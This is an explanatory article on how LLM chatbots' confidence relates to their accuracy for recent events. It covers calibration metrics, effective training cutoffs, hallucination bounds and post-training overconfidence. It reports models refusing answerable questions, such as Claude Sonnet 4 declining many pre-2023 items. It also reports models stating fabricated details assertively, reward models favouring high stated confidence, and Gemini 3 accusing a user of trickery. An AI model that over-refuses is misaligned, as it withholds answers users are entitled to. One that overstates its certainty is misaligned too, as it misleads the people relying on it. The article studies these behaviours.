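# Confidence and accuracy in chatbot answers about recent events, and why readers miss invented details

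## What does it mean for a chatbot's confidence to match its accuracy?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model that a company has set up for conversation. A language model predicts text by computing a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, given the text so far. Software selects one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers first fit the model to an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. They then use human ratings and scored tasks to turn the text predictor into an assistant, a stage called post-training. The model's statements about the world come from patterns in the training text, and the same computation produces both true and false sentences.

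That text has an end date, the training cutoff, after which it contains little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer page for the model that OpenAI calls its most capable, gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. For the Claude models, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives dates between August 2023 and January 2026, with a warning that a model may not be aware of anything that happened after its own date. (The edge is blurry: Anthropic also publishes a "reliable" cutoff, which can fall months before the last of the training text.)

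Web search can add information from after the model's training. The chatbot's software fetches current pages and gives the model their text along with the question, and the model predicts its reply from both. GPT-6 Astra and many other current models support this. Searching does not change the model itself, and if no search runs, the answer is based on the training text alone.

### Stale answers and fabricated details

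In the invented town of Port Ellery, Mayor Dana Whitlock loses an election in June 2026, two months after a chatbot's training cutoff. In September, someone asks the chatbot, without web search, who the mayor is. The chatbot replies, "Dana Whitlock is the mayor of Port Ellery. She took office in 2022 after winning 53.8% of the vote."

"Dana Whitlock is the mayor" is a stale answer, because it was true when people wrote the training text but has since become false. The 53.8% figure is a fabricated detail, which is a specific name, date, number, quotation or source that was never true. Whitlock won 61% in 2022. The local papers printed that number, and nobody ever reported 53.8%. The model produced a plausible figure where the sentence needed one.

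The two errors call for different checks. A reader who checks the stale answer against a 2023 newspaper would find it confirmed and become more convinced of it, so that check requires a newer source. A reader can catch the 53.8% error with a good source of any date, but only if they think to check it.

Most of the literature calls both "hallucination". Anthropic (2026), in its Transparency Hub, describes hallucinating as stating false information as if it were true. It tests for this by asking factual questions on 41 subjects, without online lookup, and marking each response as right, wrong or declined. Whitlock's job and vote share would both be marked wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose a narrower meaning that covers only confident errors, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge (wording that marks a claim as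 uncertain) would not count. The Port Ellery reply is a hallucination under both definitions because nothing in it marks any doubt.

### Three things that go by the name of confidence

"Confident" can mean at least three things here, and for the Port Ellery reply they come apart.

Internal confidence is the probability that the model itself assigns to its answer. For an answer *y* of *T* tokens to a question *x*, it is the product of the token probabilities, each computed from the question and the tokens before it:

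$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Longer answers tend to have a smaller product of token probabilities, so researchers often take the *T*-th root to compare answers of different lengths (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). Multiple-choice questions are easier to handle, because one can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to sum to one. Free text is harder because different strings can have the same meaning, such as "Whitlock", "Dana Whitlock" and "Mayor Whitlock". A common solution is to run the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and see how many fall into each group. Suppose that twenty runs of the Port Ellery question produce Whitlock nine times and various other names eleven times (the town is small, and the training text seldom mentions it). Internal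 confidence in Whitlock is then about 0.45.

A chatbot's confidence may be low because the question is ambiguous, as "Who won on Sunday?" is, or because the training text contained too little about the subject. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the standard measures don't distinguish between these causes, although more training data or a search can fix only the second.

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model uses to report how sure it is. If asked for a percentage, the chatbot might answer "85%", but that number is generated text like the rest of the reply, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the 0.45. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested how closely stated and internal confidence are related. They had 30 openly available models answer questions from eight classification tasks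 and rate their own answers from 0 to 10, then compared the ratings with the probabilities of the chosen options. The question-level correlation averaged 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. The tasks covered grammar, logic and general knowledge rather than news. Zhang and colleagues also caution that output probabilities can be badly calibrated, so they may not reflect the model's true uncertainty. The weak correlation therefore shows that the two measures disagree, but not which one better predicts errors.

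Assertive wording presents a claim as settled, whatever the other two values are. "Dana Whitlock is the mayor" is assertive because it has no hedge such as "probably". Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, measured assertiveness on political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which are roughly the closest material to news in this research. They found highly assertive explanations even when the model's internal certainty was low. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, found no hedges in 75.3% of the wrong answers that five models gave to factual questions.

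So a single reply can have an internal probability of 0.45, a stated confidence of 85% if someone asks, and wording that sounds completely certain. An ordinary user sees the wording, perhaps the stated confidence, and almost never the internal probability. A claim that a model is well calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies which of the three was measured.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. In symbols, for every confidence value *p*,

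$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Whether a chatbot's confidence matches its accuracy can only be judged over many answers. One wrong answer given with 80% confidence doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated, because a fifth of such answers should be wrong. Calibration also depends on the questions as much as on the model. A model that is well calibrated on old trivia may be poorly calibrated on last month's news, so a calibration figure from one set of questions may not hold for another.

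The crudest measure is overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models stated 88% confidence on average over six sets of questions and were right 79% of the time, an overconfidence of 9 percentage points. Such an average can hide errors in opposite directions because they cancel out. The same models were underconfident on the easiest material and most overconfident on the hardest.

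Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents some of the cancelling. One sorts the *N* answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *B<sub>m</sub>* is the *m*-th of *M* bins, and acc and conf are its accuracy and its average confidence.

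Suppose a model answers 100 questions about recent events. It gives 60 of the answers at 90% confidence, and 42 of those are right, which is 70%. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence, and 22 of those are right, which is 55%. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.14$$

The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *p<sub>i</sub>* in each answer and the outcome *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

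$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. In the example, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 0.42 + 14.58 + 3.52 + 6.48 = 25, and dividing by 100 answers gives 0.25. A model that gave 50% confidence to every answer would also score 0.25, because each answer would add 0.25 whether right or wrong. On this measure, the example model's confidence figures are no better than giving 50% every time. More than half of the total (14.58 out of 25) comes from the 18 wrong answers at 90%.

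The two measures have different weaknesses. ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and a model can push it towards zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer. The Brier score is harder to game. It is what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. But it mixes several things in one number: as *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. For the example the split is

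$$0.25 = 0.025 - 0.0054 + 0.2304$$

The 0.025 is the penalty for miscalibration. The 0.0054 is the credit for resolution, which measures how far the two groups' accuracies (70% and 55%) are from the overall 64%. The 0.2304 is 0.64 × 0.36 and depends only on how often the model is right. Most of a Brier score can therefore come from the difficulty of the questions, so it is risky to compare scores across different sets of news questions.

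### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Calibration alone may not help a reader judge a single answer. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the reader tell which answers are wrong, and neither would a hedge on every reply.

What that model lacks is discrimination, the ability of a confidence signal to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure has an unfriendly name, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins:

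$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{confidence}_{\text{right}} > \text{confidence}_{\text{wrong}})$$

with a tie counted as half a win. A value of 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect separation. The 64 right and 36 wrong answers in the example make 2,304 possible pairs, of which the bet wins 756, ties 1,152 and loses 396. That comes to 0.58, a little better than a coin.

The measures can give very different results. The models in the rows below all get the same 64 of 100 questions right and differ only in their confidence.

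| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% for 60 answers, 60% for 40 (the example) | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 50% for every answer | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 64% for every answer | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 95% for each right answer, 85% for each wrong one | 0.34 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The model that attaches 64% to everything has the best ECE and the best Brier score in the table, and it is useless for deciding which answers to check. The last model is badly overconfident, with an average of about 91% against 64% right, yet anyone who learned that 85% means "wrong" could catch every error. (Its ECE also shows the trouble with bins. Put all 100 answers in one bin and the figure drops from 0.34 to 0.27, though no answer has changed.)

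An overconfident chatbot that usually gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones is easier to correct than one that gives every answer the same confidence. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so a developer can shrink them towards the observed accuracy without changing it. No such adjustment can make a constant confidence value separate right answers from wrong ones. Fitting the correction requires questions with known answers, and a correction fitted to last year's events may not suit this month's.

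Even a well-calibrated chatbot may have to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate. Its AUROC, which measures this separation, was 0.71, a value they consider typical of published results on factual questions. To cut errors to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

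### The model's confidence and the reader's

Readers also judge how likely an answer is to be right, usually from its wording alone. Every measure described above for the model's confidence applies to the reader's confidence too. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) introduced two terms for the differences between them.

The calibration gap is the difference between readers' confidence in a model's answers and the model's internal confidence. If readers of the Port Ellery reply think it 90% likely to be right, they are 45 percentage points above the model's 0.45. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and readers' confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model's probabilities win the bet 80 times in 100 and readers' judgements win it 60 times, the gap is 0.20. (Yona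 and colleagues use "discrimination gap" for something else, the model's own inability to separate its errors from its correct answers.)

An answer can be wrong even when the calibration gap is small. If Port Ellery had been a large city, with thousands of articles in the training text naming Whitlock as mayor, the model might have given her name a probability of 0.95. A reader who was 95% sure would then match the model exactly, but the answer would still be wrong because Whitlock lost in June.

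## Why are recent events harder for a model than older ones?

A later cutoff might not have corrected the Port Ellery answer. If the training text had run to the end of July 2026, it would have contained a few reports of Whitlock's defeat alongside four years of pages calling her the mayor, and the chatbot could still have named her. Answers become less reliable for events some time before the cutoff, and the developer's published cutoff date doesn't show how long before.

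### The cutoff is not a single date

A model's declared cutoff is the date its developer gives. Its effective cutoff is the date at which its knowledge drops when tested, and finding it takes many dated questions. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by story, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions, and kept 1,713 after checking them by hand, or about seven for each week. Each question had to be one that nobody could have answered before the press reported the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. This ruled out questions such as "On what date in 2021 did Cinco de Mayo occur?"

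The prompt told each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. A language model then compared each answer with the reference answer and gave it 0, 1 or 2 points, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions. To find the effective cutoff, Pęzik and colleagues put the scores in date order and searched for sudden shifts in the average. Their algorithm, called PELT, chooses the number of breaks *K* and their positions *τ* so as to minimise

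$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} C(y_{\tau_k+1}, \dots, y_{\tau_{k+1}}) + \beta K$$

*C* measures how much the scores *y* within one stretch differ from one another, and *β* is a fixed penalty for each break. The penalty keeps the best fit from putting a break after almost every question, so the algorithm adds one only where it makes the stretches much more uniform. It can find several breaks in one model or none.

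xAI's Grok-4 came closest to a clean cutoff. Its score averaged about 1.7 points from 2021 until late 2024, then fell in two steps a few weeks apart, which fits xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. But when Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, it gave a date in late 2023, about a year too early.

Claude Sonnet 4 also fell in two steps, but nearly two years apart. It averaged 1.25 points on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Anthropic's declared date of January 2025 matches the later drop and gives no hint of the earlier one. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic first trained the model on text up to early 2023 and then added a smaller selection of newer text. That may be right, but their own results give a reason for doubt: at least a dozen models from nine companies, including Google, Meta and Amazon, show their first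 drop in that same month. Nine companies probably didn't all end a stage of training in February 2023. The cause could be something they share, such as the same public collections of web pages, or the questions themselves might get harder from that point. (Grok-4's average doesn't drop there, which counts a little against harder questions.)

GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, shows the largest mismatch of the three. Its only drop comes in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff, and even before the drop it averaged just 0.72.

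| Model | Declared cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Drops in tested knowledge | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |
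| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 13% |

The refusal rates matter most to a user. Out of 100 questions about events after each model's last drop, Sonnet 4 attempts about 5 and GPT-OSS-120B about 68. GPT-OSS-120B averages 0.19 points per question, so its 68 attempts earn at most 19 points in total. If each scoring answer earned one point, 49 attempts would have earned nothing, and if each earned two, about 58 would have. So GPT-OSS-120B gave an answer that had nothing in common with the right one on roughly half of the questions or more, despite being told not to speculate. Sonnet 4 can have done so on about 5 at most.

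But refusing can also withhold correct answers. Sonnet 4 also declined 29% of the questions about events before February 2023 and 47% of those in its middle period. Post-training can teach a model to decline questions past a certain date even where the training text covers them, so a drop in the scores can reflect refusals as well as missing knowledge. The scores are also noisy, because a model can guess the winner of a tennis match half the time and the scoring model sometimes gave points to plausible wrong answers. Neither source of noise should hide a fall as steep as Sonnet 4's, from 0.93 to 0.05.

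The models in the table all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But an average of ten news outlets had covered each story in the test. A mayoral election in a small town would get much less coverage, so the models are probably less accurate on local news than they were in the test.

Why would a model's knowledge run out before its training text does? Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, had looked for the answer in the training text itself, using older models whose data anyone could inspect. They collected a version of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages for every month from April 2016 to April 2023 and checked which month's version each model predicted best. Their measure was perplexity, which for a text *y* of *T* tokens is

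$$\text{perplexity}(y) = p(y)^{-1/T}$$

Low perplexity means that the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that came next. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The RedPajama model's training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from 2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in that data was older than 2023. Cheng and colleagues found two reasons. A 2023 web crawl contains many old versions of pages, some from 2016. The software that removes duplicates also misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so old versions accumulate. Repetition can also favour newer text. For models trained on a collection called the Pile, the effective cutoff (the date of the versions a model predicts best) almost exactly matched the date of the collection's Wikipedia copy, March 2020,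 because the Pile's makers had counted that copy three times. When developers trained the same kind of model without the repeats, its effective cutoff moved earlier.

For New York Times articles, by contrast, the effective cutoff fell where the web crawls ended. An article normally stays as published, whereas the training data can include many older versions of an encyclopedia page alongside the newest. This suggests that a model could reproduce a report of the June election fairly well and still answer "Whitlock" when someone asks who the mayor is, although Cheng and colleagues did not test questions of this kind.

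A model can also know about events after its declared cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn people who score models on "future" events not to treat that date as a guarantee. It may cover only the main body of training text, and material that developers collect later for post-training can contain newer information. In one of their examples, GPT-4o had a declared cutoff of October 2023 and found no record of a meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues add that this could have been a good guess, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. They accept only the model's release date as a firm limit, and even that fails if the company adds newer facts to the instructions that precede every conversation.

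### Details that the training text mentions only once

The invented 53.8% and the outdated name have different causes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model can be bound to fabricate details even if its training text contains no errors and the world never changes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Both proofs are about how base models, which are text predictors before any post-training, handle facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

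The argument rests on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. When many items appear only once in a sample, the sample has probably missed many others. If a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthdays appear only once, Turing's estimate is that about 200 of the next 1,000 such statements would concern people whose birthdays aren't in the text. The model can only guess those birthdays, and it would be wrong 364 times in 365.

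The model could avoid the error by saying "I don't know". But a base model learns to continue text the way people write it, and people who bring up a birthday usually state the date. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. For a model trained on *N* examples, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

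The left side is the share of the model's responses that are wrong. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data. *E<sub>c</sub>* is the set of possible wrong answers to question *c*, so it has 364 members when the answer is a birthday.

The last term, *δ*, is a looser measure of miscalibration than the definition of calibration for individual answers. It covers all the responses to which the model gives more than a certain small probability. Taking these together, *δ* is the difference between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the text it is imitating. Ordinary pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero. A model that said "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person would have few errors but a large *δ*, so the inequality would still hold.

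Put in 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, and the bound becomes

$$\text{err} \ge 0.20 - 0.005 - 0.015 - \delta = 0.18 - \delta$$

A well-calibrated base model would then get at least about 18% of the birthdays wrong. This bound is useful only with a lot of data. It is uninformative with only 10,000 examples, because the third term alone is about 0.90.

The bound assumes that each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and states each fact in a single form, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training text does. These assumptions are strict, and Kalai and colleagues expect real errors to be more frequent where several of them fail. The requirement of a small *δ* matters most for chatbots, because post-training often disturbs calibration. Kalai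 and colleagues state that errors are inevitable only for base models, since a program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never invent anything. They blame the survival of these errors in finished chatbots largely on tests that reward guessing. The formula also does not give exact error rates. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) examined the original bound in practice and found that the weights on its terms varied considerably with the model and the data, so the work relies only on the general relationship.

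Neither proof is about news, so applying the bound to details of recent events is an inference, though Kalai and Vempala come close to making it. They remark that references to books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, except perhaps those published in the last day or so, which no one else has mentioned yet. The same should hold for news. Thousands of documents repeat a national election result within a year. If the training text ends a few days after a vote, it may contain only one report of a council election result, and it will lack many similar results altogether. If half of the statements about such late details appeared only once, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the calculation above would give 0.48 − *δ* instead of 0.18 − *δ*.

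However, news details are less arbitrary than birthdays. A winner's vote share in a two-way race is much more likely to be 54% than 94%, so a guess will come close more often. The singleton rate also depends on how developers prepare the text, since many papers reprint the same agency story and removing duplicates can reduce a hundred copies to one. Finally, the bound doesn't imply that a model gets facts mentioned only once wrong. An algorithm that memorised every example would answer those correctly and fail on facts missing from the text. Real models may not memorise that well, but this is a separate weakness.

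Asking a chatbot the same question several times can expose an invented detail. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. If internal confidence is measured by how often the model repeats an answer, its confidence in any of those dates would be low.

### Confidence in answers that have gone out of date

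Repeating the question is less useful for detecting an outdated answer. If the training text consistently names Whitlock as mayor, all twenty runs may produce "Whitlock", even though she was defeated in June.

*The Geometry of Forgetting*, a 2026 preprint by Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, looked for some other trace of the change inside the model. The researchers took the full histories of 1,342 facts from Wikidata, an open database, about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. They turned these histories into 3,511 questions, each about a particular year between 2010 and 2026, and put the questions to six open models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

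A program then compared each answer with the history. When a fact had changed since the cutoff, some wrong answers named the person who held the post at the cutoff, as "Whitlock" does. Others named an earlier holder. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, for example, Meta's Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, who had left before the model's cutoff. The rest gave a name that isn't in the history. Llama 2 named the holder at the cutoff 165 times, an earlier holder 190 times and someone who had never held the post 864 times. This small, old model was therefore much more likely to invent a name than to give an outdated one. For Google's larger Gemma 2 9B, outdated and invented names were almost equally common (127 and 135).

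While a model computes an answer, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe on them, which is about the simplest detector there is:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The probe multiplies each activation in *h* by its weight in *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and uses *σ* to convert the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the weights to predict whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff, then tested the probe on facts not used in the fitting.

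The probe could do well just by detecting the year in the question, because a fact can have changed since the cutoff only if the question is about a later year. To rule this out, Elbadry and colleagues fitted and tested the probe only on questions about years after the cutoff. This lowered its AUROC by 0.07 on average, to between 0.83 and 0.95 depending on the model. Detectors based on uncertainty or correctness, including token probabilities and agreement among ten sampled answers, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57 on the same task, where chance is 0.5.

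It would be easy to conclude that stale answers look exactly as confident as right ones. The preprint's own numbers don't go that far. Those AUROC values compare changed facts with unchanged facts, and on many of the unchanged ones the small models had invented a name. Such answers look uncertain too, so an uncertainty score has little chance of picking out the changed facts. A direct comparison uses entropy, which is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens:

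$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers on unchanged facts, 1.99 for outdated names like Tuchel's and 2.93 for invented names. Outdated names were therefore somewhat more uncertain than correct answers, but not by enough to identify them reliably. Of the outdated names, 31% had higher confidence than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if there were no difference. A warning threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the outdated names.

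These figures are based on 18 to 190 outdated answers per model. They exclude answers like "Whitlock", which name whoever held the post at the cutoff. The training text may have supported those names more consistently, so confidence in them could be even higher.

Elbadry and colleagues then tested pairs of models with different cutoffs. They chose facts that had changed between the two dates, gave both models the same question about each fact, and scored it with each model's own probe. Over twelve pairs, the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher "changed" score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. The researchers conclude that the probe detects something about the model's knowledge and not about the question. This is good evidence, but it is hard to rule out that each probe merely learned which years fall after its model's cutoff, since its training labels depend on that cutoff. Such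 a probe would show the same pattern. The restriction to later years protects the main AUROC from this problem more clearly than the paired test.

Such a probe must rely on indirect signs, because no training text can record a change that happened after it was written. An intervention by Elbadry and colleagues suggests that one such sign may be the number of rival names the text gives for a post. When they amplified a direction in the activations that separates outdated answers from correct ones, the model's preference for the name it had given fell, and in most models rival names gained. Something similar happened with correct and invented answers, so they interpret the direction as competition between names rather than staleness itself. Removing the direction changed fewer than a tenth of the answers, which suggests that the models make little use of this information when they answer.

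All six models are small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and Elbadry and colleagues leave open whether larger ones behave the same way. The facts were also unusually clear-cut, with one holder at a time and exact dates of change, unlike a changing death toll or a disputed result. The probe requires the model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots never see.

### Models that do not know today's date

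Simple reasoning could catch some outdated answers. Whitlock took office in 2022. If terms last four years and it is now September 2026, there has probably been an election, and any name from an older source needs checking. But a model has no clock, so the user or the surrounding software has to supply today's date. Otherwise, the model relies on whatever date its training text suggests.

That text probably suggests a date that is too early. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so less has been written about the last months before a cutoff than eventually will be. This would fit the LLMLagBench results, where all six models in the table, when asked, gave an earlier cutoff than their developer declares.

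In the best-known case, from November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* describes how the model's replies rejected his statement that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had training data only through 2024 and at first no internet connection, and that its replies accused him of trickery. Once it could look up current information, its replies accepted the date and apologised. The story spread because it was funny (one reply mentioned "temporal shock"). Since all the reports concern one man's test, they show that the error can happen but not how often it does.

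The software around a model can affect whether it gives the correct date. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date on the consumer website but gave the date as May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's interface for developers. Another user explained that the consumer version has tools for looking things up.

A model may not treat the current date as real even when the prompt states it. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from early 2026, quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro displayed while using live search results. When asked who leads the US Department of War, the model retrieved news pages from 2026 and described them in its reasoning as looking like "alternate reality or satire". In another case, the prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and the model treated this as further evidence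 of a test. The poster reports that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the confusion mostly wasted time. But a model that treats real news as fiction could also discard it, and nobody in these threads measured how often that happens.

Sonnet 4's 95% refusal rate on LLMLagBench is probably higher than the rate people would see with undated everyday questions. Many of the benchmark's questions name a date, such as 4 December 2024, and a model can decline because that date is past its cutoff. "Who is the mayor of Port Ellery?" has no date, so it looks answerable to a model that treats the end of its training text as the present.

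## Why does an answer sound sure when the model is not?

When a chatbot invents a vote share for Dana Whitlock, its uncertainty exists only in the probabilities it assigns to possible figures. To complete the sentence "She took office in 2022 after winning ... of the vote," it might give 53.8% a probability of 0.04, 54.1% slightly less, and spread the rest over dozens of other figures. The software picks one, and the reader sees it stated as fact, with no sign of the alternatives.

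The sentence has no hedge because people who write such sentences usually know the figure. A reporter covering a council election has seen the count and gives the winner's share without an "I think". A reporter who hasn't seen it will usually leave the figure out or quote someone who has. A model trained on thousands of these articles learns that a percentage follows "after winning", and it will write one even for elections whose results it never saw. This explanation is an inference from how training works. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that training mostly on written internet material limits the range of hedges a model can learn. It suggests adding podcasts, news transcripts and everyday conversations to the training data.

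Some of the assurance comes from post-training rather than from the training text. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 and Llama 2 models answer exam questions and signal how certain they were. The base models hedged more often than they used phrases such as "I'm 100% certain", while the versions trained on human feedback did the reverse.

### How post-training changes calibration

OpenAI gave an early example in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its researchers took part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and compared the probability GPT-4 gave to each option with how often that option was right. Before post-training, the two generally matched. Afterwards, calibration was significantly worse. GPT-4 is several generations old by now, and the exam didn't cover news. But the comparison concerns internal confidence, so post-training had changed more than the model's tone. (It also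 had clear benefits. GPT-4 became much better at TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.)

A small calculation shows how this can happen. In pretraining, the loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose the training text completes a certain sentence with one name 70% of the time and with another name 30% of the time. If the model gives the first name a probability of *q*, its average loss is

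$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where it is 0.61. At *q* = 0.95 it is 0.93, so training moves an overconfident model back toward 0.7.

Much of post-training maximises a reward instead. Suppose the first name earns a point 70% of the time and the second name earns one the other 30%. The average reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$$

which keeps rising until *q* reaches 1. The best-scoring model always gives the first name. Its internal confidence is then 100%, and it is still wrong 30% of the time. Developers often add a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, so real models may stop short of this.

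*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one model, Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained further on example conversations, and a version trained after that on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The first two were trained with the kind of loss used in pretraining, and both were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. Size seems to matter less, since even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated when answers with the same meaning were counted as one.

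### Human raters and reward models

The pairs of preferred and rejected answers come from people who compare two replies to the same prompt. Developers commonly use them to train a reward model, a second language model that scores replies. For a prompt *x*, a chosen reply *y<sub>c</sub>* and a rejected reply *y<sub>r</sub>*, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\bigr)$$

where *R* is the score and *σ* turns the difference into a probability. The loss is small when the chosen reply scores well above the rejected one. The chatbot then learns to write replies with high scores, so if raters tend to reject a certain kind of wording, the chatbot learns to avoid it.

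Zhou and colleagues counted hedges in four public datasets of such comparisons and found them in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters disliked hedges such as "I'm not sure" and did not favor emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", so plain statements did best.

Half a percentage point is a small difference, and the hedged answers may also have been worse in other ways, since writers tend to hedge where they know least. Zhou and colleagues avoided this second problem by giving a public reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". The openings named no city, so the score could depend only on the wording. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

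Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models have a similar bias toward high stated confidence. They made two copies of each reply that people had already chosen or rejected, then added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the reply. When chatbots trained with such rewards answered a set of common-sense questions, their stated confidence clustered near the top of the scale, while the same models used a wider range before preference training.

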